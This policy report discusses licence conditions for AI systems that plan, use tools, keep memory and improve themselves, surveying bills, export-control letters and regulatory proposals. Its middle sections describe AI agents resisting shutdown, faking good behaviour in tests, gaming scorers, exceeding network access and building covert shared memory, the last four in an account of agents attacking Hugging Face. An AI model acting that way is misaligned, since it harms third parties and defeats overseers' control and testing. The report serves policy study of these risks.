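# Licence conditions for AI systems that plan, use tools, remember and improve themselves

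## What is an AI licence, and what is a capability condition?

An AI licence is official permission to do something with an AI model, such as train it or release it to the public, that would otherwise be unlawful. A licence condition is a duty that the licence holder must meet or risk losing the licence. A capability condition is a licence condition that applies only once the system has a particular capability. Proposals for AI licensing mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some of these proposals would impose extra duties once a system can plan across many domains, operate software tools, keep a memory across months of work, or improve itself.

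No federal AI statute in the United States requires such a licence. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and federal policy rested mainly on company pledges and executive orders. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a 2023 white paper, lists licensing last among ways to make developers follow safety standards, after voluntary certification and a regulator with power to punish. It leaves open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at the time.

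### Licences, registration, notification and voluntary testing

Under a licensing law, a company that has heard nothing from the regulator has to wait. Several similar arrangements don't require the company to wait.

Registration means putting a company on an official list, usually without judging whether it should be doing what it does. Notification means telling the government about a plan or an event and carrying on. Both appear in a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found in a developer's models.

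American legal usage does not clearly separate licences from registrations. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, governs how federal agencies make decisions. It defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, statutory exemptions and any "other form of permission". An American lawyer may therefore call something a licence that counts only as a registration in this report.

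Under voluntary testing, developers do not need permission. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework under which developers can choose to give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer that declines breaks no law. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order contains an express statement that it creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

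A power to block a model is closer to a licence, but differs in who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model's release or use only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Release would be lawful unless the government proved its case. With a licence, the applicant generally has to prove eligibility to the agency's satisfaction, according to the reference site USLegal.

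A software copyright licence is something different, a private permission from the owner of a program or model saying who may copy or modify it. When Meta publishes a Llama model for download, its licence terms set out what Meta allows users to do, but they do not determine whether a state allows the release.

### From application to revocation

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) sketches a licensing regime for the United States. Under this kind of regime, a developer that wants to release a new model applies for a licence and supplies evidence, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and an account of how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The agency then grants or refuses the licence.

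A licence normally comes with conditions. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, would require information security (secure facilities, access controls and programmes against insider threats) and evaluation of the model at regular intervals during training and again before release. After release, the developer would have to monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

The agency uses inspections to check whether the licence holder is meeting those conditions. Officials may demand records, visit sites or run their own tests. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a pending bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require AI laboratories to give the head of a new federal department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

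Variation means changing the terms while the licence is in force. It probably matters more for AI than for most licensed products, because people keep learning new things about a model after its release. Anderljung and colleagues note that researchers have regularly discovered new capabilities by giving a model tools, rewording its instructions, or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). They want developers to repeat the risk assessment when they learn something significant of this kind, and a regulator could then tighten or relax the conditions. Suspension halts the activity temporarily, typically until the holder fixes a problem. Revocation ends the permission, making the activity unlawful again.

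The nearest thing to a real American case came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The department counted remote access by any foreign person as such a transfer, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

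A second letter on 26 June, whose wording Tech Policy Press printed, dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the recipients were organisations on an attached list, those organisations' foreign employees, or Anthropic's foreign employees. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that "A license is no longer required".

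Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this was licensing, and a bad version of it, because the government had used export law to take a model off the market with no formal testing process, no agreed threshold of danger and no new statute. That seems right, since for up to eighteen days Anthropic needed official permission for something it had been doing freely. But a licensing regime needs more than a licence requirement. Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, made a related point when he noted that the process for sending such letters differs from the process for issuing a licence, as S&P Global reported. The department imposed a requirement, made an exemption and then withdrew the requirement altogether. A capability condition needs something more durable, a licence that the holder keeps and the agency can amend.

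### Where a licence could apply, and who would hold it

Smith divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how licensing each stage might work. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres. OpenAI would hold one to train a model in them and apply for another before offering the model to customers.

Smith's scheme has no separate stage for internal use, even though a developer can put a finished model to work inside the company, writing code or designing the next model, long before any customer sees it. Later documents do name internal use. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft bill lists "development, deployment, or internal use" as separate things that agencies other than Commerce could not suspend. The June letter also applied directly to some internal use, through its effect on foreign staff.

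The table adds internal deployment and use by customers to Smith's stages. The conditions for compute, training and release follow his suggestions. The condition for internal deployment comes from a proposal that the commentator Ben Lorica discusses in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), and the condition for use is only an illustration.

| Stage | Likely licence holder | A condition that would fit |
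|---|---|---|
| Acquiring compute | Owner of the data centre | Keep facilities and hardware secure |
| Training | Developer | Test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals |
| Internal deployment | Developer | Evaluate the model before using it to build its successor |
| Release | Developer | Show that the model behaves safely, and fix problems that testing revealed |
| Use | Business that runs the system | Have a person approve payments above a set sum |

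A law could use one licence instead of five. In Smith's account, a single licence granted before development begins could impose duties at every stage. Or the law could require a licence only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. But by deployment, a thief may already have copied the model from a badly secured cluster. Capability conditions have a similar problem, because a regulator that licenses only public release has no control over a highly capable model that its developer never releases.

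### Four kinds of trigger

Any such law also needs a rule for when its duties begin.

Under a compute threshold, licence conditions apply once training has used a stated number of arithmetic operations. A bill now before the U.S. Congress would set that number at more than 10^26 and let a cabinet secretary propose a replacement definition by rule.

A company-size trigger depends on the developer's finances. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

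A use trigger depends on what someone does with the system. For example, one of the two legal grounds for the June letter to Anthropic was an export rule about items at risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use", as Mayer Brown explains.

A capability trigger depends on what an AI system can do, not on who made it or what it is for. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the executive order of 2 June told three federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The framework is voluntary, so this capability trigger does not lead to a licence requirement.

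The categories mix in practice. Anthropic's framework combines company size with model size. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by capability, as foundation models (broadly trained and widely adaptable) that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. But they expect such models to be those trained with far more compute than any before.

### The four capabilities in a month of bookkeeping

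It helps to specify what has the capability. A model is only the trained network. A system is the model together with its software, tools, memory and permissions. The harness is the part of that software that lets the model act in steps, call tools and manage its context, which is the text it can work from at a given moment. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. The same model can be used in both a chat service and an agent.

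Suppose a joinery firm with six employees has an agent handle its accounts for October. The owner tells it to keep the books, pay what is due and close the month on the 31st. Each morning, the harness gives the model the new emails and bank transactions, then carries out the commands in the model's output.

Planning means breaking a goal into steps, ordering them and revising them when things change. For example, if payroll falls on the 28th and the firm's biggest customer is late paying, the agent sends a reminder and delays a supplier's payment by five days. That is planning in one narrow field, whereas the licensing proposals concern a broader capability that would work equally well for finding new premises or running a recruitment round. A legal trigger has to specify how much planning a system must be capable of, and across what range of tasks. The word "planning" alone is not enough,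 because the definition of artificial intelligence in a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) already includes systems that solve tasks requiring human-like planning and learning.

Tool use means the model's output causes other software to act. The agent reads the bank feed, posts entries to the ledger and sends payments. Much of this capability comes from the agent's permissions. Without access to the bank account, the same model could only recommend a payment.

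Long-term memory is information that a system keeps and uses across sessions. On the 3rd, the owner mentions that the timber merchant tends to charge twice for delivery, and the agent saves a note. On the 24th, in a new session, the agent reads the note and catches the duplicate charge on the latest invoice. The memory here is a stored file, but a system can also retain information through further training that changes its weights.

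Self-improvement is when a system raises its own capability or its successor's. In the second week the agent writes a small program to match receipts with payments, and makes fewer mistakes afterwards. Lorica would call this a bounded improvement, as opposed to one that improves the process for generating further improvements. An agent that ran experiments on its own harness, kept whatever raised its accuracy and then found better ways of choosing experiments would be getting close to the second kind. Lorica asks whether it counts as self-improvement when engineers use a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or when the agent runs the experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear answer, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit.

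In this example, only the planning depends mainly on the model. The joinery firm and its software supplier decide on the bank access and the saved notes, and the model's developer may know nothing about either. If only the developer holds a licence, conditions on tools and memory can cover only what the developer controls about how customers set up their systems.

### What a capability can change in law

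A capability can determine whether a system needs a licence. For example, a law could require developers to apply for a licence only if their agents can do a month of unfamiliar office work unaided. The June executive order's threshold for a "covered frontier model" works similarly, but meeting it leads to voluntary cooperation rather than a licence requirement.

It can also add duties to a licence the developer already holds, perhaps because of how much compute it used. This is a capability condition in the strict sense. For example, if tests showed that a licensed model could do useful AI research, the developer might have to evaluate it before using it to build a successor. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, finds that requirement more practical than a ban, at least in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

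The law can also forbid a capability outright, so that no licence is available. The Sanders and Casar bill does this for "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, applies the term to AI systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The term also covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A better harness might count as an easy modification, so a developer could arguably be in breach because of software that nobody has written yet.

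The same bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules, and would then require federal approval before advanced systems could be deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department's head would decide what counts as "advanced" and could change the threshold over time, Wilkins reports. In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill.

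How exact a definition has to be depends on which of these effects follows from it. If a regulator wrongly concludes that a licensed model can plan, and this leads to an extra round of testing, the developer loses some time and money. Some violations of the Sanders and Casar bill would carry up to 20 years in prison, so a developer needs to know beforehand what "plan and execute" means and which test would determine whether a model can do it.

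## Why single out planning, tool use, memory and self-improvement?

The case for singling out planning rests largely on the difficulty of testing, since an agent capable of escaping human control might behave well whenever it could tell that it was being tested. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell concluded that developers should not be permitted to build such agents. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the reasoning at greater length in a September 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy Podcast.

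### The case for forbidding some planning agents

The article proposes banning some long-term planning agents, or LTPAs. An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans, which it ranks by how much it predicts each will advance a given goal over a long period. Even a poor planner can meet that definition, so the ban would cover only LTPAs that could escape human control and take over infrastructure. Cohen said in the interview that some LTPAs would be harmless and even "magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of how to build those.

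The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that gives a system's actions a score, called the reward, and adjusts the system to earn higher scores. People control the reward, and they can withhold it or switch the agent off. An agent that was good enough at maximising reward would earn more if it controlled the reward itself and nobody could interfere. In short, Cohen argues that very advanced reinforcement learners will be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising it requires removing anything that might cut it off.

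An agent that plans further ahead has much more to gain by resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect one unit of reward a day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that someone shuts it down for good. Over ten days its expected reward is about 9.95 units, and resisting shutdown so that the daily risk fell to 0.01% would raise that by only about 0.5%. Over 1,000 days the same cut in risk would raise its expected reward from about 632 units to about 952, a gain of about 50%. Since the risk never reaches zero, the agent can always gain something by reducing it further.

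The conclusion holds only under assumptions that Cohen set out in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world. It must gather information whenever that is worthwhile, and it must not lose much by experimenting with its own inputs. It must be unable to rule out that tampering with the source of its reward would bring high reward, and a takeover must be possible.

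The tampering assumption is probably the most open to dispute. Cohen finds it much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and he doesn't know what in human development makes the difference. If developers could reproduce that difference in training, the argument would fail for the resulting agents. It is also unclear how many current systems fit the description. In 2024 Cohen called language models an "unholy hybrid" that owed its strength to imitating human text, with fairly weak reinforcement learning added. He thinks a pure imitator of people would be much safer, however well it imitated them.

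Such agents are also hard to test. A developer can test whether an agent would escape by giving it a real chance, but the agent may then succeed. The developer can instead stage a fake chance, but this works only if the agent doesn't recognise it as fake. An agent that does recognise it has a strong reason to behave well, because good behaviour is how it gets released. Cohen warned that staged tests could work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, without showing anything about agents that can tell they are in a test.

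Cohen and colleagues would forbid sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The law would have to use proxies for the ability to escape control. In the Center for AI Policy Podcast interview, Cohen suggested a list of dangerous capabilities, with estimates of the compute and the kind of training that such an agent would need. Systems that purely imitate people could be exempt. He accepts that the ban would also stop some agents that would have been safe, and he wants the rules to loosen once researchers can verify safety. The ban would then become something like a licence condition, and a developer could get permission by proving its agent safe.

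The argument supports the claim that very long plans are dangerous more strongly than the claim that a ban is the only answer. Cohen himself has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens, so nothing that happened afterwards would affect its choices. He admits that this would be inconvenient for some uses because the agent couldn't deal quickly with the outside economy. But a licence could in principle require such a design, and the developer would still have a product to sell.

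### What each capability adds to the risk

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond planning. Bengio and Cohen also worked on the *Science* article, so the paper develops the same view and is not independent support for it.

Planning lets a system take more steps without a person approving them. If the joinery firm's agent could only draft one payment at a time, the owner would see each mistake before it cost anything. An agent that handles a whole month's work can base twenty later decisions on one bad one. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting an AI to short-range planning, which would make it less able to form complex and dangerous plans. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

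Tools determine what a system can affect. Bengio and colleagues call the range of a system's possible actions its affordances. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot act on the world. Internet access alone adds many, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts an agent that carries out a cyber intrusion by itself with a chatbot that advises a human hacker, who still has to decide to break in.

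Ending a session stops whatever the system was doing if it has no long-term memory. A system with long-term memory can carry a mistaken aim through a restart, and can use a password it found in an earlier session. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) makes goal persistence one of its three measures of agency, alongside rigid preferences and independent operation.

Self-improvement makes old test results unreliable. Suppose a regulator licenses a system in March on the strength of its tests, and by June the system has rewritten its own harness. The March results are now poor evidence of what it can do. Engineers cause a milder version of this problem when they add tools or fine-tune a model, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that researchers don't yet understand how such changes will affect performance. But the licence holder knows about those changes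 and can report them, whereas a system might change itself without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

Bengio and colleagues point out that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an agent might try to improve itself even without being told to. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose voluntary safety policies cover the wider risk from AI systems that do AI research.

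The combination probably matters more than any one of the four, because each capability removes a limit on the others. A planner with no tools has to hand its plan to a person, who can refuse to carry it out. With tools it can act on the plan itself, and with memory it can carry on after someone ends the session. If it can also improve itself, the results of the tests that justified its permissions may no longer apply. This interdependence also gives a regulator some choice about what to limit. Bengio and colleagues would accept limits on a system's knowledge, its range of actions or the length of its plans to reduce the danger, so a system with very narrow permissions might be allowed to plan far ahead.

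A licence condition that depends on four capabilities is hard to draft. If it applied only to systems with all four, a developer could avoid it by leaving one out. If any one were enough, it would cover every chatbot that can search the web. A rule based on how far the capabilities had developed together would be better targeted, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether it applied to them.

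### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of this reasoning is about systems that nobody has built, but an incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about existing ones. During OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

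OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

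The attack seems to have started with test problems that may have had no solution. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the problems. But they reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

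OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it discovered its agents' role the next day.

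Hugging Face's investigators instead believed the agent was looking for benchmark materials and reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's account of the aim is probably better, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

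The agents in the incident planned over a longer period than a single agent would have managed. They divided up the work over several days, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. The incident also involved tool use, because the agents did all the damage by operating software.

Memory is the more surprising case, because OpenAI hadn't given these agents a shared long-term memory. They made one out of storage that existed for another purpose. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file as external memory and others came across it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by another of the investigators, describes research projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes". A licence condition that covered only memory supplied by the developer would not have applied to the memory these agents made.

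The agents in the incident made their group more capable by pooling their discoveries, but OpenAI's account does not describe them changing their own weights or training a successor, which is the kind of self-improvement that matters most here. OpenAI's training did reinforce some earlier cheating, and the company thinks this may have made the research model more prone to cheat. Cotra fears that future agents could draw newer models into a group like this one and try to align them with the group's interests.

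The evidence for the argument about LTPAs is mixed. The agents tried to interfere with the process that scored them, which resembles the tampering that Cohen predicts. But the published findings don't show that they tried to take permanent control away from people, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident supports the worry about testing more strongly. OpenAI's test revealed a dangerous tendency only because the agents had a real opportunity to escape and took it.

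The capabilities weren't enough by themselves, either. Some agents read the message board and declined to join in. Forlini also reports that OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. In a later test, OpenAI found that the harness and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT service could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the company's figure is right, a licence condition that covered only the model would miss much of what determines whether an agent compromises infrastructure.

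People disagree about how far the incident is evidence of larger dangers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. California sued OpenAI over it on 16 November, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still thinks the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe is close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). As Exame notes, that is a personal estimate, and the investigation of the attack gives no rate for future catastrophes.

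### Useful products, and harms that need no agent

These capabilities also make agents worth paying for. The joinery firm wants a system that can plan the month, make the payments and remember what the timber merchant does. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes such systems as a potential "substantial boon" for individuals and society. A condition covering every system with these capabilities would therefore mostly affect harmless products.

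Cohen replies that the ban would apply only above a certain capability level. That protects the bookkeeping agent if a regulator can measure the level, which is doubtful, especially for planning. He is not optimistic about finding a definition that covers only the dangerous agents, but he thinks governments can't wait for one.

Bengio and colleagues argue instead that people could have many of the benefits of AI without building agents. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals in the world. It could help to design experiments or check an agent's proposed actions. However, it is a research plan, and it wouldn't carry out tasks such as paying the timber merchant. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. A commenter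 in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly objects that a model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it rates highest.

A licence condition can be much lighter than a ban. If the joinery firm's software supplier must log payments and limit the agent's spending, the firm loses very little. The OpenAI result also suggests that some safeguards can greatly reduce the danger of a product that people still find useful. A regulator could reserve the expensive duties, such as outside testing before internal deployment, for systems that combine the capabilities at a high level.

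A harder objection to answer is that some of the gravest harms need none of the four capabilities. A model that only answered questions, with no tools and no memory, might still help someone make a biological weapon. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes a dispute over this risk. Some people argue that models with high scores on biology tests could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu, while others reply that the tests measure recall of facts that anyone could have looked up. Neither argument depends on whether the model can plan.

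The reply is that this danger is different and needs its own trigger. Cohen drew this distinction when he told the Center for AI Policy Podcast that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on mass casualties and very costly cyberattacks, was not really about losing control of AI. Companies' voluntary safety policies already include triggers based on the help a model can give. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* gives the common example of a system that can guide a novice through dangerous work. A regulator could test for this ability without measuring planning.

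The two dangers overlap because, as Bengio and colleagues note, an agent outside human control could do more damage if it could also design a biological weapon. But the four capabilities are a sensible trigger mainly for harms where the system itself takes the harmful steps. A licensing law that used no other trigger could impose extra duties on an agent that buys timber but not on a chat model with expert knowledge of pathogens.

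## Which laws, bills and proposals already use these capabilities?

No country appears to require a licence for a general-purpose AI model because it can plan, use tools, remember or improve itself. The closest law in force is the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether its developer has extra duties, but the developer doesn't need permission to carry on. In the United States, one pending bill would require federal permission to build advanced AI and would also act against systems that can modify their own functions. The schemes that rely most directly on these capabilities are non-binding proposals from campaigners and researchers.

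### From Altman's testimony to a model bill

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would form a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. When senators asked where the line should be, he said that compute would be the easiest measure but that he would prefer to define capabilities. He suggested two capabilities, changing people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. He also wanted tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer.

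Altman's proposed licence therefore depended on a model's capabilities, but his examples were mostly about persuasion and weapons. By May 2025 he had come to oppose prior approval, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, followed in July 2023. Most of its examples of dangerous capabilities again involved misuse: designing biological or chemical weapons, spreading tailored disinformation and carrying out cyberattacks. It also listed the ability to evade human control through deception. This danger comes from the system's own conduct and is much closer to the reasons for singling out planning and self-improvement.

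In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors warned that companies were trying to build general systems that could act and pursue goals by themselves. For exceptionally capable future systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, and halt development in response to worrying capabilities. They also favoured policies that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. These triggers are close to a capability condition, but the short article does not define the milestones precisely enough for a statute.

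The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill of April 2024 from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, never became law. It would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to sort AI systems into tiers of concern and require permits for the higher tiers. The sorting would at first have relied heavily on training compute. Developers of products such as fraud detectors and recommendation engines could have used a short exemption form.

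The reliance on compute was probably for convenience. Altman said in 2023 that capabilities would be the more accurate trigger but compute the easier one, and drafters who have to put a number in a bill have a strong reason to choose the easier one. Most later proposals use compute to determine who needs a licence and capabilities to determine what is forbidden.

### ControlAI's three licences and four bans

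ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a clear example of that division. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. Governments set up these institutes to study and test advanced models. As regulators, they would each issue three kinds of licence.

Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To get one, they would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable danger. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant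 automatically if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

The compute licence would apply to far more companies than the training licence. A data centre running at the limit of 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. One H100, the Nvidia chip widely used for training in 2023, can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so about a hundred of them would exceed the limit. The low limit makes it harder for a developer to avoid the training licence by splitting a large run among small data centres, but it would also require many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models to get a licence.

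The application licence is the part that would matter to the joinery firm, whose software supplier adds a harness, bank access and saved notes to a licensed model. Those additions might count as a significant increase in capability, and the supplier would then have to apply for a licence and wait. ControlAI does not specify how large an increase would be significant. The application licence partly deals with the problem that a developer's licence cannot govern what customers add later.

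The capabilities themselves come in as prohibitions. ControlAI would ban four kinds of system:

- systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks;
- "unbounded" systems, for which nobody has made a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities;
- systems able to escape their designated environment or reach outside networks;
- systems that improve or develop other AI systems.

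These bans would apply even to models below the compute thresholds. If a developer broke one, a regulator could revoke its licence, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges against it.

Some of the four bans are more absolute than others. The rule on unbounded systems works much like a licence condition, because a developer can comply by producing a good enough safety case. The rule on outside networks partly depends on the regulator's opinion, because it covers even authorised access if the regulator considers its extent unsafe. It could allow an agent that has permission to use one bank account but ban the same agent if it had free access to the internet.

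The ban on AI that improves AI has no comparable flexibility. ControlAI aims it particularly at improvements to systems that humans did not directly write, which would cover all neural networks. Read literally, it would apply when an engineer uses a coding agent to fix a training pipeline. This ordinary case led Lorica to doubt whether a ban on self-improvement could be clear. ControlAI would leave such details to an AI Safety Board, which would define the key thresholds and capabilities with help from a scientific advisory group, so developers can't yet tell from the plan which uses of a coding agent would be criminal.

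ControlAI's longer document, *A Narrow Path* (2024), places similar licences and prohibitions within an international strategy. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and later phases would build international institutions and then a science of safe, transformative AI. The group prefers bans on self-improvement to licence conditions because a condition would allow the activity once the developer had taken enough care, whereas the first phase is meant to keep anyone from reaching superintelligence at all. Neither document makes long-term memory a separate trigger.

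### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, bases the scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) on how three capabilities combine: autonomy (acting independently towards goals), generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He argues that the dangerous kind of AI is strong in all three. A self-driving car can have a good deal of autonomy but only drive, while a chat model can handle many kinds of task with little autonomy.

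His tiers run from 0 to 4. A system weak in all three properties is in tier 0, which carries no special duties. A system strong in one is in tier 1. Its developer can train it freely, although governments might ask for evidence of safety before some uses. A system strong in two is in tier 2. Its developer would have to register the training with a national authority and, before deployment, submit a safety case and independent audits for approval.

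A system strong in all three is in tier 3. A national authority would have to approve its safety and security plan before training began. To deploy it, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below an authorised limit. The developer would also have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, control and a shutdown mechanism that nobody could remove. Tier 4 is for systems that also exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation. Aguirre would prohibit these until countries agreed to lift the cap.

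Aguirre's tiers work almost exactly like capability conditions. A chat model that is strong in generality and intelligence is in tier 2, so its developer only has to register before training it. Suppose the developer then decides to train a successor to work alone for weeks at a time. If that would make the successor strong in autonomy as well, it belongs in tier 3, and the developer needs approval before training starts.

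Under the scheme, a single strong property adds some duties and only the full combination brings the heaviest, so drafters don't have to choose between requiring all the capabilities and requiring any one of them. The scheme also treats planning and tools as parts of autonomy, which is sensible because a long plan matters less if a system can't carry it out. But the duties depend on when a property counts as "strong", and the developer may not know before training whether a model's properties will meet that standard. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is cruder, but a developer can calculate in advance whether a model will reach it.

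Aguirre would also make developers of systems strong in all three properties strictly liable for harm, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. This would give developers a financial reason to leave out a capability and stay in a lower tier. ControlAI's plan has no lower tier for a developer that wants to work on self-improving AI.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

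The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model's special characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

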